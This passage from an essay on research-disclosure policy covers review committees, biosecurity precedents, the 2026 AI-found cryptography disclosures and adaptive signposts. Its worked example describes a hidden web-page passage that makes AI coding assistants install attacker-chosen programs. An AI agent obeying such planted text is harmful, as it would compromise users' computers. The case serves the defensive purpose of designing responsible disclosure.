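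### How such an analysis can mislead

The ranges are the easiest part to get wrong. When nobody can agree on probabilities, analysts usually draw each uncertainty evenly from its range, as Arzamasov notes. This isn't neutral, because the result depends on the scale. If we draw H/B evenly between 0.1 and 20, about half the futures have an H/B above 10. If we instead use a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling the same weight, half have an H/B below 1.4. The choice of scale has a large effect on the results for the three original policies, even with the same limit on regret and equal weight on the three levels of effectiveness.

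| Policy | Share of futures with acceptable regret, even scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| No norms | 17 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Strong norms | 32 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Ban | 96 per cent | 64 per cent |

An advocate of a ban could report the middle column and an advocate of norms the right-hand column, and both would have followed a standard procedure. The logarithmic scale seems more natural for a quantity that might vary by a factor of thousands, but choosing it is a judgement about which futures deserve attention, and so involves assumptions about probability. The boundaries between policies don't change with the scale, so they are better to report than the counts.

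The result also depends on how many extreme futures are included. Under the earlier estimates for a single finding, H/B could be anywhere from 0.004 to 500, but the 15 futures cover only the middle of that range. Adding three futures with an H/B of 50 would put the ban ahead of norms by 13 to 11, while adding three with an H/B of 0.01 instead would put norms ahead by 14 to 10.

A grid also treats every combination of values as equally plausible, but the effectiveness of restrictions probably varies with how much harm a finding could do. Researchers may keep quiet about an obviously catastrophic finding, which would make restrictions more effective. But governments and criminals may also try hardest to steal or rediscover such a finding. An analysis that ignores both effects can give too much weight to combinations that would rarely occur.

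The most serious omission is feedback, because the model assumes that a policy doesn't change how dangerous the research is. Under a ban, laboratories can't see one another's results, so they might overestimate their rivals and work faster, with less attention to safety. Suppose this racing increases the harm by 20 per cent under a ban and has no effect under the other two policies. The ban then passes in only 7 of the 15 futures, while norms pass in 12. The ban's largest regret rises from 0.78B to 1.8B, so the limit of 0.8B no longer applies. Open publication might also speed up the race by letting laboratories build on one another's advances, and correcting for that would favour the ban.

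A simulation like the one Reddel proposes could include these reactions, but it would need figures for how strongly each laboratory responds to its rivals, which are harder to check than H, B or e. A complicated model can also look more authoritative than it is. According to the 2026 forum proposal, if several think tanks adapt the same model, they may all make the same mistakes. It would be safer to start with a small model that critics can work through by hand, and to add racing as one more uncertainty, with values that allow it to favour either side.

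## Putting a policy into practice and revising it

A model can represent a policy as a few percentages, but the people who run the policy have to apply it to individual papers while experts still disagree about the danger and an author waits for an answer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the source of the four-level disclosure ladder, also proposes a procedure for deciding when to restrict a finding. An invented case shows how it would work and what it lacks.

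Suppose a university group discovers a short passage of text that attackers could hide on a web page to make most AI coding assistants that read it install any program the attacker chooses. Five companies make the affected assistants. The group has a finished paper, working code and a conference deadline in three weeks.

### One finding through review

The paper first needs a quick screening by a colleague who knows about computer crime but did not work on the project. The colleague asks whether anyone could use the paper to do severe harm, and whether a restriction could plausibly prevent more harm than it causes. Most papers need nothing further. The published procedure has no such step because it begins only when someone proposes to withhold something. That procedure protects readers from needless secrecy but would not stop authors who overlook a hazard, as two Berkeley physicists did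 in 1940. A laboratory should therefore have every paper screened briefly by someone who knows the field where the harm would occur.

This paper needs a closer look, so it goes to a committee. The committee must include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who took no part in the study and an outside expert on the subject. When the knowledge is proprietary, a company can use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, unless the research claims to reduce catastrophic risks or supports a decision to deploy a system. A committee made up entirely of employees could therefore withhold a result that merely embarrasses their company. Requiring at least one outsider every time would be safer.

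The members complete and sign a template with five parts, and a missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. For the coding assistants, with invented numbers, it might look like this:

| What the template asks for | The committee's entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the finding, how, and on what scale | Criminals with basic skills could take over thousands of programmers' computers |
| How plausible the misuse is, and how much harm to expect | Publication adds 1 to 20 percentage points to the chance of an attack that does 1,000 units of damage, so H is between 10 and 200 |
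| Whether redaction or controlled access is feasible | The authors can remove the passage without spoiling the rest of the paper, and the five companies can fix their products in three months |
| The level on the disclosure ladder | Different levels for different parts |
| A date or condition for reconsidering | In three months, or as soon as anyone else publishes the passage |

The template has no entry for the benefit lost by withholding a result, or for how likely the result is to stay secret. A committee could fill in every part honestly and still withhold something that defenders need more than attackers do. Both entries should be added and made compulsory.

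Here, three other groups study similar attacks, and each would take about two years on average to find the passage. The chance that none finds it within three months is 69 per cent. Ten people will know the passage, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, so the chance of no leak is 90 per cent. Multiplying these gives an effectiveness of about 62 per cent, and the restriction would prevent between 6 and 124 units of harm. If delaying one passage by three months loses between 1 and 5 units of benefit, withholding it is better even if it prevents only 6 units of harm and loses 5 units of benefit, so the members can agree on the delay without agreeing on the probability of an attack.

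They also don't have to put the whole paper on one level of the ladder:

- The public immediately gets the success rates and advice to approve every installation by hand.
- The conference publishes the method with the passage and similar examples removed, and the committee records why.
- The five companies get everything the same day, after agreeing to terms.
- The passage and the code follow in three months.

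Before the redacted version comes out, someone should ask an AI agent to reconstruct the removed passage from it. If the agent succeeds, the committee needs to remove more of the method.

A public log then shows the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering it, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the committee members who signed. Signing by name gives the members a reason to be careful. Outsiders can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee lacks independence or that the hold has continued past its date. A new committee hears the objection, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the original decision.

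However, attackers can learn where to look from a log entry signed by three specialists in a narrow subject. A standing committee that publishes its entries in batches on fixed dates would reveal less than one formed when something alarming turns up.

The authors will want proof that they were first. They can put a hash of the full paper in the log. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Nobody can turn the hash back into the paper, but the authors can later show that the two match. Before computing the hash, they should add a long string of random characters, called a salt, to the paper. Without a salt, anyone who correctly guesses a short text can confirm the guess.

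Little evidence exists yet on how well the procedure works. Raters who applied the paper's scoring rubric to eight alignment studies agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This tested only the rubric, and a committee could still make poor decisions about what to withhold.

### Two biology papers and their details

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. Health officials and scientists with a good reason would be able to see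 the full versions.

Nobody had a system for choosing who would receive the details or for sending them securely. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

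The lack of a system for sharing the details was only part of the reason. The revised papers made the danger clearer by showing that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. Officials had also argued that laboratories watching for new strains needed to know which mutations to look for. The case is therefore good evidence that people cannot set up controlled access in a few weeks, but weak evidence that redaction would have failed if such a system had already existed.

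Thirteen years later, a group led by Microsoft researchers, including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, arranged access to its work before publishing it. The group had tested the software that companies making DNA to order use to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. It used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer, without making any of them. The screening software missed many of the variants, so the researchers spent months helping its makers improve it. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

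*Science* published the problem and the remedy in October 2025. The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, which sorts them by hazard. It checks the identities and plans of people who apply for access, and those it approves must sign an agreement. Microsoft provided money to keep the service running. The arrangement allows the material to be released once it is no longer dangerous.

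The protein researchers also had an easier problem than the H5N1 researchers. A few software makers needed the full details and could distribute an improvement quickly, whereas flu laboratories in many countries wanted the H5N1 mutations and no vaccine was about to remove the danger. Other authors can still follow the order in which the protein group worked, which was to find the defenders, help them prepare a fix, arrange and fund the access, and only then publish. The improved software still missed roughly 3 per cent of the variants likely to work, which is a good reason to keep the sequences under control.

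### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. The company had first shared the work with academic experts, the US government and industry, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Naming the targets was safe because no system in use depended on either one. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process the day after publication.

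The next disclosure concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two new US standards use it because cryptographers think even quantum computers cannot solve those problems. On 15 November, the night before a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page draft in the participants' online chat. The employee asked them to share it only with close collaborators, according to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government.

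The cryptographers stayed up to work out whether the paper was an emergency. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that researchers who had reviewed the paper later said the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Rumours spread before that reassurance did. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly holding back major discoveries in cryptography. According to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, *Nature* asked in a headline the next day whether AI had cracked internet encryption, but noted that this was only a rumour. By the weekend people were worrying about RSA-2048, an encryption method that protects much of the internet and does not use lattices.

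On Sunday 29 November an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group's website. The group's 21 members, all researchers acting in a personal capacity, advise on how to disclose weaknesses. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), and many people took it as a hint. Weis then explained that the group was independent and he had not meant to announce anything.

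The same day, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the paper, posted an unsalted hash of its title. Someone had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning, according to a timeline in the newsletter thezvi. The leak mildly reassured specialists, who could tell from the title that the attack concerned lattices and needed a quantum computer.

Anthropic published four papers that evening. The review group said that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards and advised organisations to keep adopting them.

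Two days later, three US government agencies issued a more serious warning. They said that AI discoveries affected some cryptography already in use, although they saw no immediate and widespread threat. They did not identify which cryptographic methods were at risk. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that their researchers had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said that they had promptly told the government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

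### Did secrecy cause the panic?

The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it shameful that Anthropic and others had kept the lattice result secret for weeks, and blamed them for unnecessary panic. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why it had been left to people like him to reassure the public. James Lyne, who runs the cybersecurity institute SANS, told CNN that he wished the laboratories had been quicker to deny that encryption was dead.

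Kobeissi's complaint is stronger than Glazer's. Two weeks is a short time to check 283 pages of new mathematics. Claude took about a week to develop the attack on the weakened cipher published in July, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. But Anthropic could have said at any point after the first reviews that the lattice paper did not threaten RSA or any other system in use, which would have given an attacker almost no information.

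Anthropic may have hesitated because it already knew about the other weaknesses. A general assurance that encryption was safe would then have been misleading. Even a narrow assurance sets a precedent, because if a laboratory denies every false rumour, people will treat its silence about a true one as a confession. The usual solution is to comment on no rumours at all, which leaves the public to guess which are true.

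Eurasia Review suggests short, dated statements of what experts know, what remains confidential and what the public should do. It gives the example of the asteroid 2024 YR4. The European Space Agency's published odds of an impact fell from 2.8 per cent to 0.001 per cent within a week in February 2025. Astronomers could share everything because an asteroid can't exploit what they publish. Cryptographers have to withhold some information, but they could still issue their statements on a regular schedule so that the timing reveals nothing.

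In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) puts more of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the disclosure. Knodel finds it ironic that launching a group meant to give calm advice fed the speculation. A group that had already issued dull monthly reports for a year would probably have attracted less attention.

In their defence, the companies say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks. They also say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Events partly support them. Many people concluded from the harmless lattice papers that the laboratories had nothing serious to hide, but the government's warning two days later showed this was wrong.

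The companies cite Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner. She accepts caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that adversaries could make the same discoveries, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She also credits decades of open research and independent review with making modern cryptography strong. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

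Her argument supports the companies' decision to look for weaknesses and tell the government first. It gives less support to withholding the methods indefinitely, since two laboratories have already found the weaknesses independently.

The joint statement also does not meet even the lowest level of the disclosure ladder. It discloses the restriction and the reason for it, but gives no date or condition for release and doesn't name the people who decided. It also omits the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly. Naming the affected methods would tell attackers where to concentrate, which is a good reason to withhold them. That reason does not apply to a condition for release, such as a set share of internet traffic moving to new encryption.

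Even the names of the affected methods may be hard to keep secret. thezvi reports that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a widely used form of encryption, the day after the government's warning. They may have had other reasons, but observers will guess which methods are affected from what companies replace first.

Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants AI laboratories to publish their failed attacks as well as their successful ones. Organisations would then be less likely to abandon a sound method because of a rumour. The whole group has asked laboratories to share what they tried, how much effort they spent and which systems resisted. This is good advice, but a full list of the systems that resisted would expose the ones that didn't. A laboratory with an unrepaired weakness could give the full list to the review group and publish it after the repair.

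### Holds that become permanent

A hold can be hard to lift in practice, even though it is reversible and publication is not. Officials will be blamed if they release a finding that someone then misuses, but probably not if they keep it secret for another year. The people who understood the reasons for the hold also move on to other jobs, and a company may discover that the secret is worth money.

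Regular reviews do less to limit holds on publication than one might expect. If each annual review has a 90 per cent chance of renewing a hold, the chance that it is still in place after five years is 59 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if the chance of renewal is 50 per cent. How long a hold lasts therefore depends heavily on what happens when the reviewers are unsure or do nothing.

The committee template requires only a date after which the members will consider a wider release. For a finding with a fix on the way, a better rule is that the material is released on that date unless a new committee renews the hold in writing. This default would be reckless for a method of making a virus more contagious, because the method could be released if the committee forgot to meet. A hold on such a method should continue by default, but new reviewers should examine it each time and announce publicly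 that they renewed it.

The condition for release also needs careful wording. A promise to publish "once the migration is complete" could mean 2027 or 2035, depending on whose migration to post-quantum cryptography it refers to. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes later deadlines for US government agencies, which must change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign documents by the end of 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035.

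The secret is unlikely to last until 2035. Even if harmful rediscoveries happened only once every ten years on average, the chance of reaching 2035 without one would be just over 40 per cent. Replacing the encryption doesn't remove all the danger either, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and use the methods to decrypt it later, for as long as the copies contain valuable secrets. For both reasons, it makes sense to replace the encryption on the most sensitive data first instead of relying on the hold.

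### Signposts for changing course

An adaptive policy specifies in advance which observable events or measurements, called signposts, would make it stricter or looser, and pairs each with a response. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that leading AI companies already have such triggers for their own models but have not planned how to respond together with other organisations. It proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file dated plans of the form "if this happens, we will do that". Participants that did not act on their plans could lose a deposit.

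The case for the registry rests partly on experiments in which players must contribute enough money to avert a shared disaster. When players don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even if they want to cooperate. Laboratories that withhold findings face a similar problem if none knows what would make the others publish.

For publication, the signposts and responses could look like this:

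| Signpost | Change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent rebuilds a withheld tool from the redacted paper | Tighten | Withhold more of the method in similar papers |
| A trial finds that access to a paper doubles novices' success at a dangerous task | Tighten | Send all similar papers to the committee |
| Defenders miss the date for a fix | Tighten | Let a fresh committee decide on one extension |
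| Another group publishes the same finding | Loosen | Release everything that helps defenders the same day |
| Four-fifths of users have installed the fix | Loosen | Release the remaining details |
| The committee clears 50 papers of one kind without finding a serious hazard | Loosen | Stop reviewing that kind, apart from spot checks |

A signpost is useful only if it could change the decision. In the model with four futures, strong norms become better than no norms once the probability of high harm passes about 12 per cent. Suppose the current estimate is 5 per cent, and a signpost would appear 60 per cent of the time if the harm is high and 10 per cent of the time if it is low. Seeing it should raise the estimate to 24 per cent, so the policy should change. If the signpost would instead appear 30 per cent of the time when the harm is low, seeing it should raise the estimate to less than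 10 per cent, so the policy should stay the same and monitoring that signpost alone would not be worth the money.

Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed signals let harm build up. The November scare shows how quickly false alarms can become a problem, since the government's real warning came only two days after the rumours had proved false. Monitoring signposts also requires money and staff, without which it becomes an occasional meeting that gives no early warning.

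The clearest evidence that a paper was dangerous would be an attack that used it, but that would come too late to prevent the harm. The table therefore uses signposts that could appear before an attack, such as an AI agent rebuilding a tool. These can also fail to give warning, so the policy also needs a plan for what to do after an attack.

If a published finding turns out to be dangerous, its authors can ask websites to remove the code, which will at least inconvenience unskilled attackers. They can also tell defenders which part matters most. AI companies can train their models to refuse to help with the attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they are strengthening such safeguards for cryptography. If a laboratory is withholding a finding and someone else publishes it, continued silence mainly hurts defenders. The laboratory should therefore have advice and test data ready to send within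 hours, and an up-to-date list of people who need them.

These preparations are much easier to make before an emergency. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make this argument for AI regulation in general. They want governments to build expertise, set up secure channels for information, and write rules that officials can update quickly, while imposing few restrictions for now. They argue that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, the best time to act will probably have passed.

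They also claim that this would place only a negligible burden on AI companies, which is doubtful because their proposals include reporting requirements and some compulsory testing. Officials who can update rules quickly can also expand them quickly, as critics of a broad publication ban would point out. A standing committee and a tested system for vetted access carry less of this risk, since neither gives anyone a new power to forbid publication.

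### How much it is worth to learn first

Sometimes the best immediate decision is to pay for a study. The model with four futures can show how much a study is worth, using its invented numbers and valuing the whole benefit of open publication at 100 units. Suppose high harm is 20 per cent likely, and restrictions are as likely to hold as to leak. The expected loss is 108 with no norms, 95.6 with strong norms and 128.6 with a ban, so a decision-maker who learns nothing more should choose strong norms.

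Suppose a study could reveal whether the harm is high. If it is low, the decision-maker can choose no norms and lose 10 units instead of 27. If it is high, they can choose a ban and lose 305 on average instead of 370. The study would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 65, or 26.6 units.

A study that reveals whether restrictions will hold is worth much less. Strong norms are still the best choice if restrictions will hold, so the study changes the decision only if it shows that they will leak. In that case, having no norms is better than strong norms by 9.2 units. The chance of this is 50%, so the study is worth 4.6 units.

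| What the decision-maker learns | Expected loss | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.6 | |
| Whether restrictions hold | 91.0 | 4.6 |
| Whether the harm is high | 69.0 | 26.6 |
| Both | 68.0 | 27.6 |

Someone who already knows how harmful the findings are would gain only 1 more unit by learning whether restrictions hold. But which study should come first depends on the starting beliefs. If high harm is more than 90 per cent likely, learning whether restrictions hold is worth more than learning how harmful the findings are.

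Real studies are sometimes wrong, which can remove most of their value. A study that identifies the level of harm correctly 90 per cent of the time is worth 16.7 units. At 75 per cent it is worth only 3.7, less than a perfect answer about leaks. A small trial that could easily miss a doubling of novices' success may therefore not be worth running, even though it addresses the right question. A larger trial would need to use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

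The value of a study also depends on the policy in force while it runs. Suppose a fifth of the findings arrive before the study's results do. The perfect study of harm is then worth 21.3 units if strong norms apply in the meantime, but 18.8 if authors publish freely, because nobody can withdraw the papers that turn out to be dangerous.
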